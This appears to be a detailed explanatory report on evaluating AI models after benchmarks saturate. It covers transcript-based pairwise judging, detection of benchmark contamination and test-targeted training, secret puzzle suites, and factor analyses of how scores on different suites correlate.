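Cost can still separate models when their scores no longer do. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.87 per task, while the previous leader, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 84.6% at $13.62. The scores differ by only half a task out of 120, but Gemini 3 Deep Think cost more than seven times as much per task.

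Testers can keep tracking cost after scores have flattened, for example by fixing a target of 85% and recording the lowest price at which any model reaches it. No item has to change, and old results remain usable if the tester recorded their costs. But this measures how cheaply models can do something that was already possible. A model that could solve much harder puzzles would get no credit for that ability.

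Efficiency measures can saturate too if the scoring rule caps them, as it does in ARC-AGI-3. A count of total actions has no such cap, but it would stop separating models once they found the shortest solutions.

### Studying how models solve the items

Even when two models both get an item right, one may solve it more skilfully. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether such differences can supply the information missing from the scores. They used transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

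The researchers used past models to simulate saturation in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They divided releases into half-year periods and used the models from one period to predict the capabilities of those from the next. An item counted as saturated if the three best older models had all solved it. The researchers gave the prediction methods only correct solutions to these items. They then applied item response theory to the remaining, harder items to measure each newer model's real capability.

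The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model read two correct solutions to the same item, in both orders, and chose the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. Comparisons between older models of known capability showed how often the judge preferred the more capable model's solution, which made it possible to estimate a new model's capability from its win rate. If a capability gap of one unit normally produces 73% wins, a new model that wins 73% of its comparisons against an older one should be about one unit above it.

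Across 16 newer models, these predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The paper's headline improvement of 5.3 times is the ratio of these squared errors. The typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.17 units to 0.51. The baseline was also weak. Because all the models had perfect scores on the items it could use, it gave every new model the average capability of the older ones, as if there had been no progress in half a year. A baseline that added the usual progress would be harder to beat.

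The method did best in coding, where the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and it also clearly beat the baseline in cybersecurity. The gains in science and mathematics were not statistically significant. Simpler methods, such as counting features of the text or asking a judge to rate one solution at a time, did not reliably beat the baseline overall.

In one published example, two models correctly answered a physics question, one briefly and the other with a full derivation. The judge preferred the derivation both times and missed a mistake in it. When it rated the solutions separately, it gave both 6 out of 10. The judge may be rewarding impressive derivations, so a judge like this might overestimate models trained to write them.

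The method failed badly on the first reasoning models. In mathematics, the squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models from early 2025, compared with 0.24 for three other models from the same period. The previous-generation judges rated the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the written reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37. A trend based on these estimates would have missed much of the reasoning models' gain in mathematical ability.

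Closed models also provide less text to read, because their developers usually hide the reasoning. The method still beat the baseline on all six closed models that the researchers tested in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when reasoning was hidden for every model. If a tester kept the older models' transcripts, the method's estimates could help extend a series for a short time after the scores have flattened. But converting wins to capability has to start from models whose capability is already known. If a tester used one generation's estimates to calibrate the next, errors could build up, so the series would still need new, harder items to check it.

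## Leaked answers and training aimed at the test

A model can also get a top score on a suite without having the ability the suite is meant to measure. It may have memorised the answers, or its developer may have trained it on thousands of similar problems. Someone may have tailored a harness to the known items, or run many versions and published only the best result.

### Four ways to inflate a score

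Models memorise answers when test items contaminate their training data. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where public items appear in code repositories, papers and forum posts. A model that has seen an item often enough can reproduce the answer without solving the problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchleaking" and distinguishes it from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimises for a suite without using its test items.

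The main form of benchmaxxing is targeted training on the kind of problem a benchmark contains. If that kind of problem is narrow and the training covers it densely, most test items will resemble something in the training data.

A harness can contain knowledge of particular test items in its instructions, tools or search strategy. The extreme case is ARC Prize's replay program, which scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with no ability to play.

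Reporting only the best of many results inflates a score even without leaked answers or training aimed at the test. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of ten runs averages about 58%. The same happens when a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and reports only the best score. If the developer reran the version with that score, it would average 50%.

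In a related practice, a developer asks a model each question many times and submits the most common answer, which usually raises the score. Epoch AI checked for this on GPQA, a suite of difficult science questions. For eight of the models in the comparison, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developers' own scores averaged 0.7 points above Epoch AI's reruns, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each rerun had a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so Epoch AI could have detected a large inflation but not one of a point or two.

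A private test set helps against some of these much more than others:

| Source of inflation | Does a private set block it? |
| --- | --- |
| Memorised answers | Yes, as long as the items stay private |
| Training on similar problems | Only if the private items differ from the practice material |
| A harness written for known items | It blocks stored solutions, but not strategies that suit every item of that kind |
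| The best of many runs or versions | Only if each developer gets one try on the private items |

Secrecy alone doesn't keep a suite useful, because practice on similar problems can raise scores even on a private set. This fits what Akhtar and colleagues found in the few private suites they studied.

### A colour code and a tuned harness

The best-known sign of exposure to ARC-AGI comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. Models receive ARC-AGI's grids as rows of digits, and ARC-AGI's own displays show each digit as a fixed colour. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, both correct pairings. A random matching of ten colours to ten digits would get both right once in 90 tries on average.

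The model had therefore almost certainly trained on ARC-AGI material. It could have picked up the colour code from public software and discussions without its developer targeting the suite, and *ARC-AGI-3* leaves open whether the exposure was intentional. The model's knowledge of the colour code also doesn't show that it had seen any private items, or how many points its familiarity with the format added to its score.

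In its harness experiment, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games, most of which the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with the Duke harness. It stayed at 0.0% on the game BP35.

ARC Prize concludes that gains from an engineered harness on known games do not carry over to unknown ones. The example doesn't fit this well, because the harness apparently helped on TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. BP35 is also among the hardest public games for people. Still, the experiment shows that the effect of a harness can range from nothing to almost 100 points, so a score with a tuned harness on a few games is a poor guide to scores on the rest.

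### Why the private ARC-AGI-3 games are different

In the first two ARC-AGI suites, the private items resembled the public ones, so developers could train models for the test on generated items. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that a developer could produce millions of these, enough to cover most of the ideas a private item might use. A model trained on them would have little new to work out during the test.

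ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses different mechanics in its private games than in its public ones, with only limited overlap. Most of its games are not public, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public items for every private one. The public games show the format but provide little practice for the rest.

Overfitting is harder to detect by comparing public and non-public scores when the two sets of games differ in kind or difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That gap may only reflect the choice of games. If the sets had matched, it might have suggested that the model had been trained on the public games.

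ARC-AGI-3's makers distinguish two forms of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those games. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training it on many generated games that are similar or by giving it a harness with strategies for them.

Keeping the test games private prevents training on those specific games but only hinders training for the suite's general style of game. Lookalike games could still teach a model habits that help throughout the suite, such as testing each control once at the start or expecting later levels to combine earlier ideas. ARC Prize's official leaderboard therefore covers only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the suite. The foundation can enforce this rule for harnesses because it runs the tests itself, but not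 for training, which happens inside the companies.

### Items newer than the training data

Outsiders who can't inspect a model's training data have to look for signs of leaked answers in its scores. They can compare its scores on old items with its scores on items that appeared after its training data ends. Sharma and colleagues could do this with Puzzling-Bench because every puzzle has a posting date. Their main test set includes 56 puzzles from May and June 2026, and six of their nine models were trained on data that ends before May.

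All nine models scored 6 to 24 points lower on these new puzzles than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. This is only weak evidence that they memorised answers to the older puzzles, because the standard error of each drop is about 8 points and only the three largest drops are more than twice that. Two of those three belong to Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose training data runs into June 2026 and may include the new puzzles. That leaves only Claude Sonnet 5's drop of 18 points.

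The six models that can't have seen the new puzzles lost 11 points on average, and the three with later training data lost 15. If memorised answers had caused the drops, the first group should have lost more. The results suggest that the new puzzles are harder, although three models are too few to be sure. Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

A test on puzzles that contain images provides a small piece of evidence against memorised answers. Without the images, GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 26% of the 49 oldest puzzles, perhaps from the text or from memory, and 32% of the 20 newest, which it can't have memorised.

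### Twins and altered items

Writing new items to match the old ones reduces the problem of changing difficulty. The classic example is GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems that Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 to resemble the popular suite GSM8K. A model that does clearly worse on the new set was probably trained on problems from the old one.

New items can also help detect leaks without a comparison of accuracy. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a test in which a model has to fill in a missing part of an item that it could not work out from the rest. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded much less often on newly generated finance and machine-learning questions than on existing suites. They still sometimes succeeded on the new questions, probably because the answer options follow patterns. A correct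 guess on an old item therefore doesn't prove a leak, and the success rate on new items shows how often models can guess correctly without one.

A tester can also alter the old items. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried this on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained small language models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. The share of problems the models solved hardly changed with up to ten copies, but rose sharply at around 100.

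Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems without changing the numbers, or changed the numbers without changing the wording. Either change eliminated the whole gain, and the models solved almost none of the altered problems. But their largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without leaked solutions, so the experiment can't show what a model with real mathematical ability would learn from leaked solutions.

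MaxxBench applies the same idea to programming. It changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from another suite, DeepSWE, and updates the automatic checks to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports these results from its own run of both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
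| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

These drops are consistent with training on the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder. Testing a model known not to have seen the originals would show how much harder the altered tasks are. Both models also kept about four-fifths of their scores, so most of what they can do on the original tasks carries over to the altered ones.

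If nobody has written new or altered versions, a tester can compare scores on two existing suites. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used models' scores on an older mathematics suite, MATH-500, to predict their scores on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American competition. Only models released after the competition could have trained on its problems. If the answers had leaked, those models should have scored higher on AIME than their MATH-500 results predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones did score slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues don't rule out a modest effect.

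### Models that recite the test

The most direct evidence of a leak is a model writing out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for this in four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. The researchers counted another item as leaked only if the model wrote out both the item's complete question and its reference answer.

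Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced from memory 96% of HumanEval, a suite of short programming tasks, and 80% of GSM8K. It once wrote out four HumanEval tasks in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

To measure how much the leaks raised scores, the researchers rescored each model with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 suites fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. But this method assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked item without the leak, so the new average is a lower limit on its true score.

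On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2% overall and 17.2% with the leaked items marked wrong. Since 19.9% of the items had no detected leak, these scores imply that the model solved about 86% of those items and 92% of the leaked ones. On this measure, the leak inflated its overall score by only about 5 points, but that could be too low because the model may have memorised other items without reciting them. The true inflation is between 5 and 74 points, so the effect of a leak on a score can be very uncertain even when the leak is proven.

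Leaks can also reveal the scoring rules. In one task from Terminal-Bench, the suite of command-line jobs, an agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. A hidden check requires each of the four voices to stay within a certain range, but the instructions mention no ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions, it included all four ranges. Textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, so this example alone is weak evidence of a leak. But while solving 63 tasks normally, the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of them, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be wrong.

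### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and faulty items. Its 500 repair tasks come from public software projects, so the problems and the original programmers' fixes are both online. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI first examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some checks required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others tested for extra features. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, the highest score possible on the suite without cheating would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

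Some models nevertheless passed tasks that looked close to impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the hidden check required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django, the software it was repairing. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months.

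OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the fix and could have revealed it, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the suite a model had seen in training. The evidence clearly shows that models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish the share that each model remembered, so nobody can correct the trend for this effect. OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's probe found leaks there too, but they were fewer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

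### A game that nobody can prepare for

None of these methods deals well with targeted training, because a model that has practised a whole kind of problem will also do well on new and altered examples of it. Epoch AI addresses this by keeping the kind of problem secret.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions, each with a single best move. A program generates them by playing six random moves for each side and then letting the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searches for positions where the weaker version missed the only best move. The positions are new, so a model can't have memorised them. The best model scored under 40% in December 2025. Five human players rated 1700 to 2400 each tried about 20 of the puzzles, and the best two scored 75%.

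But developers know that this suite tests chess, so they could generate a million training positions in the same way. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) has the same design, but its 100 positions come from a variant of another well-known game that Epoch AI does not name. Epoch AI also withholds the prompt, example positions and transcripts.

The two suites are most useful together. If a new model gains 30 points on chess and none on the mystery game, its developer has probably trained it on chess. If it gains on both, the cause is more likely to be improvement in a skill both games require, such as planning. The gains matter more than the scores, because the two games may differ in difficulty.

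When test items are secret, outsiders can't check them for faults. Generality Labs, an auditing firm, reviewed *Chess Puzzles* in October 2026 and found that some Claude models often ran out of their token budget before giving a move. Epoch AI fixed this in a second version. Secret items may also leak over time, as with any semi-private set.

### When practice counts as progress

Training on practice problems can make a model better at maths, just as working through a thousand algebra problems makes a student better at algebra. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's separate set of practice problems, the models' predictions improved on altered problems in 14 of 17 conditions. The models had never seen the altered problems, so they had learned something that carried over, whereas memorised answers did not carry over.

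Whether a gain from targeted training counts as progress depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can solve a certain kind of puzzle, targeted training is a legitimate way to gain that ability, provided that the test items are new. The very small network that did well on part of Pencil Puzzle Bench can solve those puzzles. In programming, this kind of progress is valuable in itself, because people want working programs and don't care how the model learned to write them.

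A higher score gained by training on similar games doesn't show that a model can quickly learn something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people who had never seen the games, so the comparison is unequal if a model has already played thousands of similar ones. Few people need an ARC-AGI game solved, so the score matters mainly as evidence of wider ability. Targeted training can weaken that evidence even when it produces real skill at the games.

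A harness that works on only one game adds only its designers' knowledge of that game, but one that helps with many unfamiliar tasks is an advance in its own right. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to finished models, before developers built it into the models.

The main difficulty in measuring a trend over several years is that models get different amounts of practice. Suppose an older model scores 20% with no practice and a newer one scores 80% after a lot of it. If the older model would have reached 65% with the same practice, only 15 of the 60 points come from other improvements. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed giving every model the same task-related training before comparing them. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but for most closed frontier models they would need the developer's help.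 The results would also measure how well a model does after practice, not how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

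## Whether scores on different suites rise together

A model that beats another on science questions usually beats it on programming and puzzles too. This agreement is the main statistical argument that suite scores reflect general capability, because scores on different suites would rise separately if developers improved their models only by training for one suite at a time. The strength of the argument depends on how closely the scores agree and why.

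### Correlation and principal components

Suppose five models take four suites, two of puzzles and two of programming tasks:

| Model | Logic puzzles | Grid puzzles | Writing code | Repairing code | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| E | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

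Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfectly in step). For scores x and y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Every suite in the table has a mean score of 30%. The five models' scores differ from that mean by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 percentage points on logic puzzles, and by −10, 0, −20, 10 and 20 on writing code. Multiplying each model's two differences together and adding the products gives 700. The squared differences add up to 1,000 on each suite, so the correlation between the two suites is 700 / 1,000, or 0.7. The two puzzle suites correlate at 0.9, as do the two coding suites, and each puzzle suite correlates with each coding suite at 0.6 or 0.7.

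Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of suite scores that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here every suite gets a weight of one half, so this first component ranks models by their average score. Each suite has a variance of 200, for a total of 800, and the first component has a variance of 640, so it explains 80% of the total. The second component, puzzle scores minus coding scores, explains another 15%.

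Models A, B and C all average 20%, so the first component doesn't distinguish them. But C scores three times as high on puzzles as on coding, while A and B score higher on coding. A component can explain most of the differences among a group of models and still miss the most important fact about one of them.

The same table could also be described by giving each model a puzzle ability and a coding ability that tend to rise together, instead of a general ability and a leaning toward puzzles. Either pair of numbers explains 95% of the variance, so the analysis can't show whether a single general ability exists.

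### How large the first component is

Scores on real suites correlate about as closely as scores on the invented ones. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between suites. Rank correlation compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores. The median is 0.79 for suites in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for suites in different categories. The small difference suggests that subject matter explains little of the correlation.

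Several analyses find one dominant factor behind scores on different suites, but the share of variance it explains varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, based on 156 models and ten suites. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and finds up to three factors larger than random data would produce. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which covers a wider mix of suites, the first component explains only about half. The share depends on which suites are included, because two very similar suites raise it and an unusual one lowers it.

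The second component in that analysis is only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at office work and computer use but relatively weak at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had put much of its effort into agents that write code, so the pattern probably reflects what the company chose to train its models to do.

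### Predicting a score from other scores

If a few factors determine most scores, a model's results on some suites should predict its results on the rest. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan et al., 2024) reduced scores on a fixed set of standard suites to a few capability measures and used those to predict performance on selected other tasks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) did not require a fixed set. It collected 2,604 public scores from 84 models on 133 suites, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-suite pairs, and introduced a program called BenchPress to predict the missing scores.

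BenchPress first converts percentages to the logarithm of the odds. It then predicts a score by combining the suite's average, the model's general level and a correction for the model's strengths and weaknesses. To compute the correction, it gives every model and every suite two numbers. It multiplies the model's first number by the suite's first, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results. BenchPress predicted hidden scores better with two numbers than with one or with three or more.

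BenchPress predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for guessing the suite's average. GPT-5.5, given the scores of five similar models, had an error of 4.7 points when the names of models and suites were withheld. With the names visible, its error fell to 3.5 points, perhaps because it had memorized some published results.

A median doesn't show how large the worst errors are. The program's 90% prediction intervals are typically 27 points wide, so a prediction of 60% has an interval from about 46% to 74%. That is precise enough to decide whether a test is worth running, but not to rank two close competitors.

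Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 models, using only models released earlier and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the typical prediction error because they include each known score as an error of zero. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 scores. With ten of them known, ten of the 21 errors are zero and the median is the smallest of the other 11, so the reported error of 0.5 points is roughly the error of the best prediction.

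Puzzle scores help predict scores on other suites. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five suites that best recover all the other scores, they found the puzzle suite ARC-AGI-1, three exams and a rating from programming contests. A correlation between two suites can mislead, however. Scores on GDPval, which covers professional work, and WideSearch, which covers web research, correlate at 0.99, but only five models had scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the high correlation to those models differing mainly in overall strength.

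### Release date, size and training

In a group of children aged 5 to 15, spelling scores correlate with running speed because older children are better at both. Similarly, AI models' scores on different suites can correlate because later models tend to be better at everything. The first component of scores on human mental tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance, and in most studies of AI models it explains more. This difference doesn't show that the models are more general than people, because the models span years of rapid progress.

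Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release date. For 19 models on five suites, the first component explained 90% of the variance in scores. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend in release date from each suite's scores, the first component still explained 77%, and all the correlations between suites stayed positive. Release date therefore doesn't account for most of the agreement in this sample, although the sample is small and progress was not linear.

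Model size could have a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning tasks on a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters, so size explains part of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor, which accounts for 72% of the variance the tasks share, is mostly a stand-in for model size. The thesis's preferred analysis includes size and uses S-shaped curves, and it splits that factor into two large ones and a smaller one. But S-shaped curves alone produce nearly the same split, so including size did not cause it. The number of large factors depends partly on the curve shape the researcher assumes.

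Size also can't explain all the progress. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that open-weight models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. As new models came out, these scores stayed fairly stable on four of six suites but kept rising on hard mathematics.

A more basic reply to both objections is that removing size and date from the scores removes some of the general capability along with the distortion. Larger training runs are one way to make a model more capable in general, and later models benefit from what developers have learned.

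Shared training is a harder objection to answer. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single ability underlies many unrelated tasks, and improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds produce a large first component, but on tasks that no developer has worked on, scores should rise in the deep world and stay flat in the contingent one. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

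### Models that invent puzzles for each other

An unusual task that developers probably haven't targeted would help distinguish the two. One candidate is *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), in which pairs of models take turns setting each other puzzles. The proposer writes a short program that checks an answer, along with an answer that is meant to pass. The program might accept, for example, any whole number whose square ends in 444, and 38 would pass because 38² is 1,444. The opponent sees only the program. The proposer scores if its own answer passes and the opponent finds none, and the opponent scores if the proposer's answer fails.

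Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each. Inventing a good puzzle was much harder than solving one, and proposers won only 16% of rounds. As proposers, GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its rounds, GPT-5.5 won 38.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 1.8%, although Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it received.

Across 13 models, skill at inventing puzzles had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ARC-AGI-2 scores (rough 95% range 0.7 to 0.97). Across 14 models, it had a correlation of 0.57 with scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a suite of software repairs (0.05 to 0.85). Skill at solving puzzles correlated at 0.80 with both suites. The two ranges for inventing puzzles overlap, so the difference between those correlations is suggestive at best.

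The correlation is also high in large part because the models range widely, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. Among the four best proposers, the ranking barely agrees with ARC-AGI-2 (a correlation of −0.2), because GPT-5.4 is by far the best proposer but has the lowest ARC-AGI-2 score of the four.

Still, a correlation of 0.90 on such an odd task favours the "deep" explanation, if developers hadn't trained for it. However, in 2025 researchers trained a model called AbsoluteZero on programming puzzles it generated itself, and companies may have done something similar.

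### Uneven profiles

The same study shows how much two models of similar overall strength can differ. The ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-Bench Pro scores come from public leaderboards, so test conditions may vary.

| Model | Rivals' puzzles solved | Rounds won as proposer | ARC-AGI-2 | SWE-Bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 33.8% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.5% | 18.6% | 5.8% | 37.9% |
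| Grok 4.20 | 79.8% | 13.4% | 55.0% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.5% | 13.3% | 24.2% | 53.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini solve rivals' programming puzzles almost equally well, but their ARC-AGI-2 scores are 67.5 points apart. Both tests consist of short reasoning puzzles with checkable answers. The programming puzzles give their conditions in full, while ARC-AGI-2 solvers must work out each rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 mini may be much weaker at inferring rules, or at handling grids.

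Grok 4.20 scores 31 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 but 27 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. A single underlying ability can't explain both results, because the model with more of it should lead on both suites. The gaps are too large to be sampling error, though different test conditions may have contributed.

Lowering a model's reasoning effort can reduce some scores much more than others. At low effort, GPT-5.5's solve rate on rivals' puzzles fell from 97.6% to 89.3%, while its win rate as proposer fell from 38.2% to 9.5%, so a test of solving alone would have shown only the smaller drop.

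### An index with four axes

The problem becomes more obvious when people are on the same scale. Many people do well on abstract puzzles but near chance on expert science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A version of Epoch AI's capabilities index from the end of August 2026 therefore gives each test taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, instead of one. The expected score on a suite is

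score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where σ is the logistic function, g is the score from guessing, d is the suite's difficulty, and the weights a₁ to a₄ set how much each ability counts. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

The researchers named each axis after the suites that depend most on it. They also placed nine groups of people on the axes, from average adults to committees of experts.

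| Axis | Typical suites | Best models compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capability | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but with no current models tested |

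The four-axis version predicts left-out scores much better than a one-axis version. The lead it gives the models in science mostly reflects how many fields they can recall facts from. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people working outside their own field score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

The human placements are less certain than the table suggests. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The analysis therefore assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Experts have mostly taken hard knowledge tests, so their lead in fluid intelligence depends partly on the first assumption. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and put the best models below the average person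 in fluid intelligence.

### Old factors and new models

Factors estimated from older models may fit newer ones badly. On four suites, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those since September 2024. The decline looks like growing specialisation, but the last group has only four models, and two of the suites, a general knowledge exam and a school mathematics problem set, were close to saturation by then, which lowers correlations.

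BenchPress offers better evidence because it covers more models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the 17 newest models and predicted their scores from older models and some of the new models' own results. Two factors still gave the best predictions. The program also did slightly better on an August 2026 collection enlarged to 129 models, with a median error of 4.4 points. However, it predicted the newest third of models less accurately when it learned from the oldest third instead of the middle third. Two factors may continue to be enough, but the program needs recent models to estimate them well.

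The August collection predates GPT-6 Astra, and a new training method could add a difference between suites that no earlier model shows. If every model in the invented table were like D and E, with equal scores on all four suites, one component would explain 100% of the variance. The difference between puzzles and coding would appear only when a developer released a model like C.

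## What puzzle and game scores predict about other work

Puzzle scores tend to rise with scores on programming and science questions, but most of those questions have a stored answer or an automatic check, which a lot of paid work lacks. Researchers can test how well puzzle and game scores predict performance on other work by comparing them with scores on tests made from real jobs, or by training a model on puzzles and seeing what else improves.

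### From skill to learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, set out the argument behind the ARC-AGI suites. It has four steps:

1. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task, by building in knowledge or by supplying enough practice.
2. A machine's skill at a known task is therefore poor evidence that it can learn other tasks.
3. Intelligence is better defined as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills.
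4. A test of intelligence therefore needs tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is the classic case of built-in knowledge. In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers expected a chess program to need them too. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions and scoring them with an evaluation function its engineers had designed. In Chollet's view, neither the machine nor what the field learned by building it was useful beyond similar board games.

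AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go and improved by playing against itself. To learn chess, it played about 44 million games, roughly 200 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for 60 years. DeepMind trained it separately for each game, so the version that mastered chess could not play Go.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which builds on AlphaZero's method, found faster ways to multiply matrices. But people first had to turn matrix multiplication into a game and train a new network on it, so much of the adaptation was still human work.

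Skill at chess is reasonable evidence of wider ability in a person, because people have to learn chess, and the abilities they use to learn it would help with other subjects too. It isn't evidence of wider ability in a machine that reached the same level another way. In an extreme case, a program could store a vast table of game situations with a good move for each, and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries, it could master any video game, but it would still be helpless in a game missing from its table.

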